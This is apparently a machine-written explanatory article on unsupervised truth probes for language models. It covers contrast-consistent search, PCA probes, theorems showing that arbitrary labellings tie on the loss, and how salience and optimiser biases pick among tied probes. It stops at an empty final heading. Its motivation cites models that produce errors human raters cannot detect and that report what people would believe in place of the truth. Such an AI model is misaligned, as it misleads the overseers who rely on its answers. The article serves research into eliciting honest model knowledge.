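# Salience and simplicity as tie-breakers between truth probes with equal loss

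## Truth probes and what their training objective leaves undecided

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to classify text as true or false. Most probes learn from examples that people have marked true or false. Since 2022, researchers have also trained probes without these labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Many classifiers give opposite outputs for a statement and its negation, and most of them have nothing to do with truth. They all score equally well on the training objective, so something else determines which one training produces. Some researchers expect training to produce a classifier that tracks truth, because truth is prominent in the activations or simple to read out of them. Others think the classifier will track whatever the prompts and data happen to make prominent.

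### Why anyone wants a probe without labels

People cannot label claims as true or false if they cannot check them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) begin *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with two ways ordinary training goes wrong. A model trained to imitate human writing picks up common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Both problems come from the training objective, so Burns and colleagues do not expect larger models to fix them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about current systems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and expect it to grow as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

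*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a gender-prediction task on which pretrained models did far better than people, whose labels were right 60% of the time on the test set and 53.8% of the time on the training set. Prompting a model with the human labels did not bring out this ability. The labels were also perfectly consistent, so checking them for contradictions would not have revealed the errors.

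In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things hidden from the person asking. They warn that a system can easily generalise from its training towards answers that humans would evaluate as true, which differ from honest answers wherever humans are wrong. A probe trained on human labels may likewise learn "a person would call this true" instead of "this is true", and the two are almost impossible to tell apart on questions people can check.

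One response is to collect labels on easy questions and hope the probe generalizes to hard ones. The other is to use no labels, and the problem of choosing between probes with equal loss is clearest there.

### From text to contrast pairs

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These vectors are the activations. Their length $d$, the width of the model, runs from about a thousand to many thousands. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token in one chosen layer and write it $\phi(x)$ for a text $x$. A linear probe scores this vector by its projection onto a single direction $\theta$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

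$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The output is supposed to be the probability that $x$ is true. With labels, training would adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs matched them. Burns and colleagues replace the labels with contrast pairs. They complete a yes-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", with "Yes" to get a text $x_i^+$ and with "No" to get a text $x_i^-$. Exactly one of the two is correct, and the method doesn't require knowing which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review.

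The two texts differ in another respect, though: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and in raw activations this difference is large. A probe could satisfy the logic of negation perfectly just by detecting the answer word. Normalisation is meant to prevent this. It subtracts from each "Yes" activation the average $\mu^+$ of all "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No":

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

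Afterwards, the two groups no longer form separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, a step they describe as less essential. The probe takes the normalised activations as its input.

### The loss of contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains the probe by minimising a loss with two terms, averaged over all pairs. The first is the consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \big(p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1\big)^2.$$

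It is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies this completely and is useless, so Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

This is small when at least one of the two outputs is close to zero. The useless probe now pays 0.25 on each pair. The confidence loss would not work alone either, since a probe that outputs 0 for everything brings it to zero; that probe pays a consistency loss of 1. A probe with outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 pays 0.01 for inconsistency and 0.09 for lack of confidence. To answer a question after training, one averages the two estimates of "Yes",

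$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big),$$

and takes the verdict to be "Yes" if the average exceeds 0.5. The loss also leaves open which side of the probe means "true", and Burns and colleagues settle this in their evaluations by counting whichever of the two readings gives the higher accuracy.

The confidence term was meant to exclude the useless probe, but it also builds in some preference for prominent features. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn on five datasets where full CCS reached accuracies between 87% and 100%. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The latter did not recover when they blocked the useless solution by other means, fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing directions along which the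 training data do not vary. They explain that a confident output requires a large projection, and for a $\theta$ of fixed length the projections are largest along directions where the activations vary most. Consistent with this, adding the confidence term to probes trained on film reviews turned the learned direction towards the directions of greatest variance.

Burns and colleagues also describe a probe that uses variance openly and has no consistency loss. For each question they take the difference between the normalised activations of the pair,

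$$c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-),$$

and find the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. The sign of a question's projection onto this direction is the verdict. The reasoning is that the two texts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so once normalisation has dealt with the answer word, truth should account for most of what remains. This PCA probe comes close to CCS in average accuracy.

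### Two theorems about tied probes

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features in a language model behave like truth under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself does not support this idea.

Their first theorem concerns an arbitrary function $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every question. It could record the correct answers, or the results of coin tosses. The theorem states that the probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ attains the lowest possible CCS loss and that its averaged output on each question is $h(q_i)$. The proof is a matter of substitution:

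$$L_{\text{cons}} = \big(h(q_i) + 1 - h(q_i) - 1\big)^2 = 0,$$

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0,$$

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\big(h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big) = h(q_i).$$

The second line holds because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the braces is zero. Both terms are squares, so neither can be negative, and the loss is therefore optimal.

Four questions are enough to see it at work. Take "Are cats mammals?", "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", "Is grass green?" and "Is the Moon larger than the Earth?". The true labels are (1, 0, 1, 0). An arbitrary labelling that marks the first two questions 1 and the last two 0 is (1, 1, 0, 0). The corresponding probes give these outputs:

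| Question | Truth, "Yes" text | Truth, "No" text | Arbitrary, "Yes" text | Arbitrary, "No" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is grass green? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, each probe's outputs add up to one, and one output of each pair is zero, so both probes have zero loss on all four questions. The arbitrary probe still gets the second and third questions wrong. The loss cannot distinguish between these two probes or the other fourteen ways of labelling four questions. Probes with the same loss but different verdicts are loss-equivalent.

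The second theorem shows that ties also occur between realistic, imperfect probes, whose sigmoid outputs are never exactly 0 or 1. For any probe $p$ and any target labelling $g$, we can construct a new probe that has the same loss as $p$ and gives the verdicts of $g$. The new probe keeps both outputs of $p$ where the verdict of $p$ agrees with $g$, and replaces each output with one minus itself where they disagree. Flipping both outputs changes the sign of $p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1$ but not its square, so the consistency loss does not change.

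For the confidence loss, Farquhar and colleagues need a small correction. The original term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, a lopsidedness for which they see no reason, and they substitute

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.3 gives a "Yes" verdict. Flipping the outputs to 0.1 and 0.7 changes the verdict to "No". The symmetric loss stays the same because the smallest of the two outputs and their complements is 0.1 in both cases, whereas the original confidence loss drops from 0.09 to 0.01. The second theorem therefore holds only for the corrected, symmetric loss. This restriction is minor because the original asymmetry favours low outputs, which has no connection with truth.

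### When a linear probe can express an arbitrary labelling

Both theorems use probes that look up each question in a list of labels and set their outputs accordingly. A linear probe has only one direction and one constant, and perhaps no choice of the two produces the verdicts (1, 1, 0, 0). Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that arbitrary probes with optimal loss exist, and leave open whether a given kind of probe can express them and whether training would find them. In their account, inductive biases determine which probe training finds, meaning whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution among several that fit equally well. They name the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible sources of these biases, and know of no robust argument that any of these leads to the desired result.

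For small enough training sets, linear algebra shows what a probe can express. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations of question $i$, for $n$ contrast pairs. Normalisation makes the $u_i$ sum to zero and the $v_i$ sum to zero, so each group spans at most $n-1$ dimensions and the two together span at most $2(n-1)$. Assume that the activations are in general position, meaning that they satisfy no linear relations other than those that follow from these two sums. This requires $2(n-1) \le d$. Then for any numbers $a_i$ that sum to zero and any numbers $b_i$ that sum to zero, some direction $\theta$ satisfies $\theta \cdot u_i = a_i$ and $\theta \cdot v_i = b_i$ for every $i$.

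Take any labelling with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros, at least one of each. Choose a positive number $c$, set $a_i = c/n_1$ where the label is 1 and $a_i = -c/n_0$ where it is 0, and let $b_i = -a_i$. The $a_i$ sum to zero, as do the $b_i$, as required. With $b = 0$, the outputs on each pair are $\sigma(a_i)$ and $\sigma(-a_i)$, which sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. The verdicts match the labelling. As $c$ grows, the confidence loss approaches zero, and so does the total loss.

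In the four-question example, this takes six dimensions. Projections of 5, 5, −5, −5 for the "Yes" texts and the opposite signs for the "No" texts give outputs of about 0.993 and 0.007 and a loss of about 0.00004 per pair. The true labelling reaches the same loss with 5, −5, 5, −5.

A probe can produce all of the $2^n$ possible labellings except "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything, which normalisation rules out. Either of these would require the projections of all the differences $u_i - v_i$ to have the same sign, but normalisation makes those projections sum to zero.

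This condition holds in only some of the original experiments. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from most of their datasets and trained on 60% of them, which gives 600 pairs for any one prompt. The condition then requires $2 \times 599 = 1{,}198$ dimensions. GPT-J, a text-generating model, has a width of 4,096 and meets this requirement. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has a width of only 1,024 and does not. The exception is COPA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions with only 500 examples, where UnifiedQA is wide enough because 300 training pairs require 598 dimensions.

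Having fewer dimensions than activations does little to prevent a probe from fitting arbitrary labels. The construction above fixes every projection exactly, but a low loss needs only projections with the right signs and large enough sizes. For points scattered at random, a linear classifier can typically fit arbitrary labels on nearly twice as many points as there are dimensions. At a width of 1,024, that is about 2,000 points, more than the 1,200 activations here.

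These counts hold for one prompt. By default, Burns and colleagues pooled all the prompts for a dataset, nine on average, and normalised each prompt separately. Pooling gives about 5,400 pairs, so the condition requires about 10,800 dimensions. Neither model has that many, so the guarantee does not hold for either. Nine phrasings of one question probably give similar activations and constrain a probe less than nine unrelated questions would, but how much less would have to be measured. Small training sets remain common, and Schouten and Bloem note that the number of samples can easily be smaller than the number of dimensions.

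Researchers had already met a related difficulty with supervised probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced tasks that give each word type a random label, so any success must come from the probe rather than from linguistic structure in the representation. Labels at least steer a supervised probe towards the intended task during training, but CCS trains without them, and a random labelling of its training questions satisfies its objective as well as the correct one does.

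The dimension count applies only to the training questions. A probe that has fitted coin tosses on 600 questions is unlikely to give confident and opposite outputs on the next 400 pairs, so measuring the CCS loss on these pairs should expose it, again without labels. This check doesn't detect a probe that has learned a distractor present in every prompt. If each prompt includes a character's opinion, a probe for that opinion can have a low loss on new questions too, and Farquhar and colleagues found experimentally that unsupervised probes can learn such features.

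### Three candidates for the tie-breaker

Since probes that track different things can have equal loss, defenders of unsupervised probes need some other reason to expect training to find one that tracks truth. The reasons given appeal to the optimiser, salience or simplicity, and discussions often conflate them.

The optimiser adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ step by step from a random starting point and stops after a fixed number of steps, 1,000 passes over the data in the original work. Larger weights can always lower a sigmoid probe's confidence loss a little further, so where a run ends depends on its starting point and step size, and two runs on identical activations can end in different probes. On this account, the optimiser would settle on a truth probe if it reached one before the alternatives.

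A feature's salience is the share of the variation in a given set of activations that it accounts for. It is a property of the activations and exists before any probe is trained. It can change with the prompt, so the correct answer can be the most salient feature of a model's activations under one prompt but not under another. The PCA probe selects for salience in the contrast-pair differences by construction, while CCS does so less directly, through its confidence term.

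Simplicity is a property of the classifier, and a simplicity prior is a preference for the classifier that takes the least information to specify, such as one direction with small weights. Every linear probe consists of one direction, so linear probes differ in simplicity only through the size of their weights. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, can also differ in the kind of rule they use. Reading off a direction that already encodes truth might take a simpler classifier than working out what a person would believe.

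For a linear probe, a feature that is salient is often also simple and found early in training. A salient feature produces large projections from small weights, and an optimiser that starts with small weights tends to find it early. But if truth has its own direction and the activations vary little along it, truth is simple to describe without being salient. A probe then needs large weights to read it confidently, and the optimiser may settle on a more prominent feature first.

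## How training chooses among probes with equal loss

A sigmoid outputs exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, so no trained linear probe reaches zero loss. With weights of a given size, a probe's loss depends on how much the activations vary along its direction. Salience can therefore affect which probe training chooses, even though the training objective seems to leave that choice open.

### Two consistent features of different size

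Suppose the activations of a set of contrast pairs contain two features whose directions are at right angles. In every pair, one text has a projection of 4 along the strong feature's direction and the other has −4. Along the weak feature's direction, the projections are 1 and −1. Which text has the positive projection varies from question to question, and it is the same text for both features on half of the questions. Either feature could be truth and the other a distractor.

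A probe with weights of norm $w$ along a direction with projections $\pm u$ outputs $\sigma(uw)$ for one text and $\sigma(-uw)$ for the other. These add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero and only the confidence loss remains:

$$L(w) = \sigma(-uw)^2.$$

At a weight norm of 1, the loss is about 0.0003 for the strong feature and 0.072 for the weak one, which reaches 0.0003 only at norm 4. At norm 10 both losses are below a hundred-millionth, and the gap vanishes only as the norm goes to infinity. Anything that keeps the weights small therefore breaks the tie in favour of the strong feature. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and early stopping ends training before they grow large.

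The overall scale of the activations matters for the same reason, since halving all activations has the same effect on the outputs as halving the weights. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of errors in the first public code, says that the code did not normalise variance by default and that this "matters a lot" under even slight regularisation.

When the weights are near zero, plain gradient descent also moves four times as fast along the strong feature's direction as along the weak one's, because its steps are proportional to the slope of $L$. That slope is $-u/4$, which is −1 for the strong feature and −0.25 for the weak one.

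The result also depends on where the probe starts. Minimizing the confidence loss lowers the smaller output of each pair, so training reinforces the probe's initial verdicts. If four times the strong feature's weight exceeds the weak feature's weight, the strong feature determines every verdict. The weak feature's weight then shrinks, because the updates that reduce it come from pairs on which the features disagree, where the probe is less confident and the gradient is larger. A random starting direction meets this condition if it lies within 76 degrees of the strong direction, out of a possible 90, which happens 84% of the time. The other 16% of runs settle on the weak feature and, with small steps, stay there.

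Real probes show an effect of this kind before any training. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of random directions on five datasets and four sets of activations, and found an average of 64%. On film reviews, using activations from DeBERTa, the average was 81%, compared with 96% for CCS. Much of the accuracy on such an easy dataset comes from the contrast pairs, because little else in their differences varies as much as the correct answer.

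### What changes under AdamW

Burns and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so a weight with a steady gradient of 1 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.25 move by about the same amount per step. If each feature in the example sits on a single coordinate of the activations, the fourfold difference in speed disappears.

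The strong feature keeps some advantage under AdamW, because a unit of weight adds four times as much to its projection as to the weak feature's. Its projection grows four times as fast as the weak feature's, whereas under plain gradient descent it would initially grow sixteen times as fast. The 84% share of starting points doesn't change.

AdamW also limits each weight separately. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if AdamW converges when it uses all the data at every step, it converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to every weight staying between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The result covers non-convex losses but requires a loss with a continuous slope. The CCS loss has a kink wherever the two outputs of a pair are equal, so the result applies at most to runs that settle away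 from such points.

A cap on each weight can favor a feature that is spread over many coordinates, even if it has less variance. The largest projection the cap allows along a feature is proportional to the feature's separation multiplied by the sum of the absolute entries of its unit direction. This sum is 1 for a feature on one coordinate and $\sqrt{k}$ for a feature spread evenly over $k$ coordinates. A weak feature spread evenly over 17 coordinates has a sum of $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$, so it overtakes a strong feature on one coordinate if the strong feature's separation is less than 4.1 times as large. Ranking features by salience would then predict the wrong winner. Whether truth is spread more widely than typical distractors has to be measured in each model.

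In practice, early stopping probably limits the weights more than weight decay does. A weight decay of 0.01, the default in PyTorch, caps each weight's magnitude at 100. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Burns and colleagues used, 1,000 steps can move a weight by at most about 10. Whether 10 is a tight limit depends on how the activations are scaled.

### How far margin theory carries over

General results on gradient descent also suggest a preference for large separations. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained on labelled examples that some plane separates perfectly. Infinitely many directions can then bring the loss towards zero. They proved that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction with the largest margin from any starting point. For examples $x_i$ with labels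 $y_i = \pm 1$, this is the direction that attains

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = 1}\; \min_i\; y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i.$$

The loss falls off exponentially as an example's projection grows, so once the weights are large, nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the examples closest to the dividing plane. Further training turns the direction to increase their distance from the plane. This is very slow, because the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$.

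The theorem assumes fixed labels and a loss that always falls as an example moves further to its correct side. CCS has no labels, but for perfectly consistent features, a run whose verdicts have stopped changing is equivalent to supervised training on those verdicts with the loss $\sigma(-u)^2$. This loss decreases and has an exponential tail. It flattens out for negative $u$, which violates one of the theorem's conditions, but $u$ stays positive once the verdicts have settled. The theorem therefore applies from then on, and the probe moves towards the separator with the largest margin for those verdicts. If the verdicts match the weak feature, the probe moves towards the best separator for the weak feature.

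The most useful part of the theorem, independence from the starting point, therefore no longer holds. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that this part relied crucially on a strictly decreasing loss. The CCS loss does not strictly decrease when the features are imperfectly consistent. For example, if the outputs of a pair are 0.95 and 0.05, raising the 0.95 to 0.99 makes that output more confident but increases the consistency loss from 0 to 0.0016.

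Margins do matter when comparing labellings. At a large fixed norm, the pairs closest to the dividing plane account for almost all of the loss, so the labelling with the largest margin has the lowest loss. This puts coin-toss labellings at a disadvantage because their margins tend to be small. Suppose each text's activation has a part of length $r$ that is unique to it and at right angles to everything else. By adding up these parts with suitable signs, a probe can fit any labelling of $n$ pairs with a margin of $r/\sqrt{2n}$. For 600 pairs this is about $r/35$, so a feature with a separation of 1 has the larger margin unless the unique parts are more than 35 times as long. A distractor that occurs in every prompt avoids this disadvantage because its margin doesn't shrink as questions are added.

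*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam, the algorithm from which AdamW derives, maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight, whereas gradient descent maximises it relative to the length of the weight vector. The proof leaves out a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) gives formulas for how long this takes. If step sizes shrink with the square root of the step count and the unknown constants in those formulas are set to one, Adam's steps would become proportional to the gradient after about 340 steps, but its direction would come close to gradient descent's solution only after about $10^{16}$ steps. A CCS probe trained for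 1,000 steps would therefore stop long before its direction came close to that solution.

The margin that Adam maximizes can depend on the batch size. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can maximize the same margin as gradient descent on some datasets if it processes one example per step.

Research on simplicity applies mainly to probes more flexible than a single direction. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on small two-layer networks trained to separate artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent found a straight boundary even though a curved one would have been better, while Adam found a curved one. A neural-network probe trained with an Adam-type optimiser may therefore be less biased towards simple rules than one trained with gradient descent, whereas a linear probe has a straight boundary with either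 optimiser.

### When the consistency of a feature is imperfect

Features in real activations are rarely perfectly consistent. Both texts of a pair contain the same question, which can shift their projections in the same direction. Fry and colleagues separated the two effects. For a probe of length one, let $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ be the projections of the two texts. The difference $z_i^+ - z_i^-$ measures how far the probe separates them, and the sum $z_i^+ + z_i^-$ measures the shift that they share. If the shift is large, the sigmoid pushes both outputs towards the same end. Fry and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute for the CCS loss that rewards separation and penalises shared shifts:

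$$L_{\text{MD}} = \frac1n \sum_i \Big[\lambda\,(z_i^+ + z_i^-)^2 - (1-\lambda)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^2\Big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weighting between 0 and 1, unrelated to weight decay. At $\lambda = 0$, the formula depends only on separation and gives the PCA probe.

The $\lambda$ that brought the resulting direction closest to the directions found by CCS was at least 0.9 on every dataset, so CCS puts far more weight on avoiding shared shifts than on large separations. The average cosine similarity between these probes and CCS probes was 0.63, where 1 means the same direction. Between PCA and CCS probes it was only 0.17, though still well above the 0.02 for random directions. CCS therefore favors variance to some extent, but the direction it finds is often far from the direction of greatest variance.

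This can happen in the two-feature example if the strong feature gets a shared shift of 3 or −3, chosen at random for each question. Its projections are then 7 and −1, or 1 and −7, while the weak feature's stay at 1 and −1. The strong feature's verdicts don't change, because they depend only on the difference between the two projections. But its average CCS loss at norm 1 rises to about 0.108, above the weak feature's 0.072. CCS therefore now favours the weak feature, while the PCA probe still picks the strong one.

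### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem used ablations to trace the probes' tendency to align with high-variance directions to the confidence term. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed that term. On film reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained only for consistency were almost orthogonal to all the leading principal components.

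Schouten and Bloem attribute this to a weakness in the consistency term. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, all projections onto it are close to zero. Their sums are then also close to zero, so the outputs of every pair add up to nearly one. This apparent consistency has nothing to do with negation. The confidence term excludes such directions by favouring high variance, which is a disadvantage when the feature of interest is not very prominent. Schouten and Bloem argue that the shared shift should be small relative to the projections, and call this relative contrast consistency.

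They turn the idea into two criteria. One subtracts the variation of the projections from the variation of their sums, and the other takes the ratio:

$$\text{difference form:}\quad \sum_i (z_i^+ + z_i^-)^2 - \sum_i \big[(z_i^+)^2 + (z_i^-)^2\big] = 2\sum_i z_i^+ z_i^-,$$

$$\text{ratio form:}\quad \frac{\sum_i (z_i^+ + z_i^-)^2}{\sum_i \big[(z_i^+)^2 + (z_i^-)^2\big]}.$$

Lower values are better in both forms. Minimising either is an eigenvalue problem, a standard matrix calculation that needs no random starting point and returns a complete set of directions, each with a score called its eigenvalue. The difference form has the same solution as the formula of Fry and colleagues at $\lambda = 1/2$, which places it between the PCA probe and CCS.

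The criteria choose differently in the two-feature example:

| Criterion | Both features consistent | Strong feature with shared shifts of ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | Strong | Strong |
| Difference form | Strong | Strong |
| CCS loss at norm 1 | Strong | Weak |
| Ratio form | Tie | Weak |

The difference form still rewards variance, since a larger separation makes the products $z_i^+ z_i^-$ more negative. The ratio form ignores scale, so when both features are perfectly consistent, it ties them at zero. Burns and colleagues had already questioned relying on scale, because one can stretch or shrink a direction in a network's activations without changing what the network does, provided the later layers compensate. The same network could therefore store the strong feature weakly and the weak feature strongly. They also tested a scale-free search for directions along which the pairs form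 two tight clusters, which would also produce a tie in the example.

Schouten and Bloem tested both forms on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On the datasets where CCS gave the same accuracy from every starting point, both forms matched it almost exactly. On the others, their accuracy was mostly between that of CCS's best and worst runs. Both forms also did well where the PCA probe failed. When the researchers took activations at the final full stop instead of at the answer, the PCA probe scored between 51% and 56% on number comparisons, city locations and product reviews, while the difference form scored between 93% and 99%. The activations still represented truth in these cases, in the second or fourth principal component.

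The eigenvalues help explain when CCS is unstable. On the product reviews, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, which suggests that the contrast pairs isolated a single feature. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on exactly the datasets where CCS's accuracy varied between runs.

On COPA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions, two eigenvalues stood out. The leading direction tracked whether an answer described something unpleasant. For a question about what happened after a host served dinner, the answer that his guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. This direction picked the right answer about half the time. The second direction did so 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs. The truth direction was therefore consistent across negation but ranked below the direction for tone.

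Several directions can be consistent even in carefully built data. Schouten and Bloem took statements about which country a city is in, and varied the country and whether the sentence contained "not". Of the three leading directions, one separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and the third separated statements with "not" from those without.

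### Random seeds and the lowest loss of ten

The random seed sets the probe's starting direction in each training run. Across 30 seeds, Schouten and Bloem found negligible variation in accuracy on five of their nine datasets when they used activations at the answer. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. With activations at the full stop, accuracy on EntailmentBank, a dataset built from grade-school science questions, ranged from 48% to 94%. If different starting directions lead to different features, we would expect accuracy to vary this widely and, in clear cases, to cluster around two separate peaks.

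Supervised probes behave differently because the labels direct all runs to the same target. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered test loss by an average of only 0.008 compared with a typical seed, while replacing a simple linear probe with the best architecture lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

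Burns and colleagues dealt with the variation by running CCS ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. In the two-feature example, if the weights have similar norms, this procedure selects the weak feature only when all ten runs end on it. A single run ends on the weak feature 16% of the time, but all ten do so only about once in a hundred million attempts. The selection therefore helps if the strong feature is truth, but almost eliminates the chance of finding truth if it is the weak feature.

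Selection also fails when all runs converge on the wrong direction. Fry and colleagues followed the same practice on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short texts, using activations from the encoder of UnifiedQA (the part of the model that reads the input). The selected CCS probe was 52% accurate. The PCA probe reached 78% on the same activations and a supervised probe 89%, so the activations did contain the information. The CCS probes from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with one another, but only 0.09 with the supervised probe. CCS reached 98% on the decoder, which produces the model's answer, although its outputs were much less confident there than on the encoder.

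## The view that truth stands out in the activations

When two features are equally consistent under negation, probe training tends to favour the more prominent one, so it should find truth if truth is more prominent than its rivals. Burns and colleagues think it often is. Their evidence is that the truth direction is easy to find, even with very little data or with methods simpler than CCS.

### Few pairs and simple methods

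Burns and colleagues tested how much data CCS needs by training it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, with 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but very few were often enough, and on some datasets a single pair gave good accuracy. Results from such small samples varied widely between datasets.

Two details weaken this test. For each model and dataset, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt that made the model's own answers most accurate, and choosing that prompt requires labels. Also, if the averages that normalisation subtracts came from a single pair, each activation would equal its own average, so both would become zero and training could not change $\theta$. Unless the averages came from a larger set of unlabelled texts, the one-pair results only measure the accuracy of random directions.

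If the averages did come from a larger set, success with one pair implies something specific about the activations. Write the difference for question $i$ as $c_i = s_i t + e_i$, where $t$ is the truth direction, $s_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the right answer, and $e_i$ is everything else, at right angles to $t$. With one pair, the PCA probe is simply $c_1$, and it scores question $j$ by

$$c_1 \cdot c_j = s_1 s_j \|t\|^2 + e_1 \cdot e_j.$$

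Suppose truth accounts for 10% of the variation, with $\|t\|^2 = 1$ and $\|e_i\|^2$ about 9. If the other 90% is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the last term is typically about 0.28, and one pair is enough to sort more than 99% of questions correctly. If the 90% is spread evenly over only nine directions, the last term is typically about 3, and accuracy drops to 63%. Truth can therefore be easy to find even if it accounts for a small share of the variation, as long as no other single direction accounts for nearly as much.

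Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that do without the CCS loss. One is the PCA probe. The other is their scale-free search for two tight clusters, called bimodal salience search. With $z_i = \theta \cdot c_i$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_i \mid z_i < 0) + \operatorname{Var}(z_i \mid z_i \ge 0)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)}.$$

If the projections cluster around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, each cluster has a variance of 0.04, and the ratio of their summed variances to the overall variance is about 0.08. A single bell curve centred on zero and split there gives a ratio of 0.73. The search starts from 20 random directions and keeps the result with the lowest ratio.

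| Method | Mean accuracy, five models | Accuracy on T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| PCA probe | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| Bimodal search | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 90.5% |

Calibrated zero-shot uses the model's own answers but shifts the threshold so that each of the two answers comes up half the time. All three unsupervised methods beat it on average. Because PCA and the bimodal search work almost as well as CCS, Burns and colleagues conclude that truth often lies in a high-variance direction of the contrast-pair differences, and that true and false examples often form separate clusters there.

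The means leave out T0, a model already trained on nine of the ten datasets. Its results fit the salience view poorly. T0's own answers and a supervised probe both reach 90.5%, so its activations contain the right answers, but the PCA probe reaches only 65.3%. Even on the other five models, the supervised probe is 13.6 points ahead of the PCA probe.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the direction stays prominent when a model's answers get worse, by putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. On UnifiedQA, this lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The PCA probe fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%, and the bimodal search rose from 80.0% to 83.4%. But a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to the unusual format rather than imitating the errors.

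The direction also carries over between tasks. CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues speculate that correct and incorrect answers differ especially sharply in the activations on easy tasks such as classifying Amazon reviews.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

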